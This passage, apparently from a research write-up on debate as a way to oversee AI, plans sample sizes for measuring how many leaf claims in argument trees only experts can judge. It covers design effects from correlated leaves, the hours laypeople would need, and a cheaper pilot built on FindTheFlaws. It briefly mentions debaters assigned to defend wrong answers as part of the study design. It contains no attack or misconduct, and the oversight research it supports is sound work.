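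This design measures the share among all leaves. To measure the share among contested leaves, pairs of debaters would argue about the same questions. One debater in each pair would defend a wrong answer and choose which claim to dispute. The three groups would then judge the claims on which the debates ended.

### How many leaves to test

If the leaves are independent, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of d is

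n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share. For a share of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives about 460 leaves.

Leaves from the same tree are not independent, however. They concern the same subject, and the same person may have written them all. Yeadon and colleagues faced a similar problem with three solutions to each question, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single solutions. When planning a study, researchers can multiply n by

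1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of leaves tested per tree and ρ is the within-tree correlation, a measure of how much more alike two leaves from the same tree are than two from different trees. With ten leaves per tree and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The study would then need about 1,280 leaves from 128 trees.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. With a correlation of 0.05, about 660 leaves would be enough, while a correlation of 0.5 would require about 2,500. A small pilot could give a rough value before all the trees are built. Testing more leaves from each tree helps less than one might expect. At a correlation of 0.2, testing 30 leaves per tree would still require 104 trees, or about 3,100 leaves.

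If ten laypeople each spent 15 minutes on every one of 1,280 leaves, they alone would need 3,200 hours. The researchers could save time by first having the laypeople judge each leaf without tools, then continuing with only the leaves they could not settle.

A margin of error of 2 percentage points would distinguish a share of 5% from one of 20%, but it could not show that the share is below the 0.35% in the earlier example. To show that, researchers would have to test about 850 independent leaves and find no expert-only ones. They would need considerably more leaves if those from the same tree tend to be alike.

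A cheaper first step would be to give laypeople the sentences from *FindTheFlaws*, since specialists have already judged them. This would directly compare laypeople and specialists on the same small claims. Ten sentences from each of the 113 questions would give 1,130 sentences. With the same assumptions of a 5% share and a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points. The result would not apply to argument trees in general, because all but ten of the questions are about surgery or Lojban, and a sentence in an argument isn't always a leaf.
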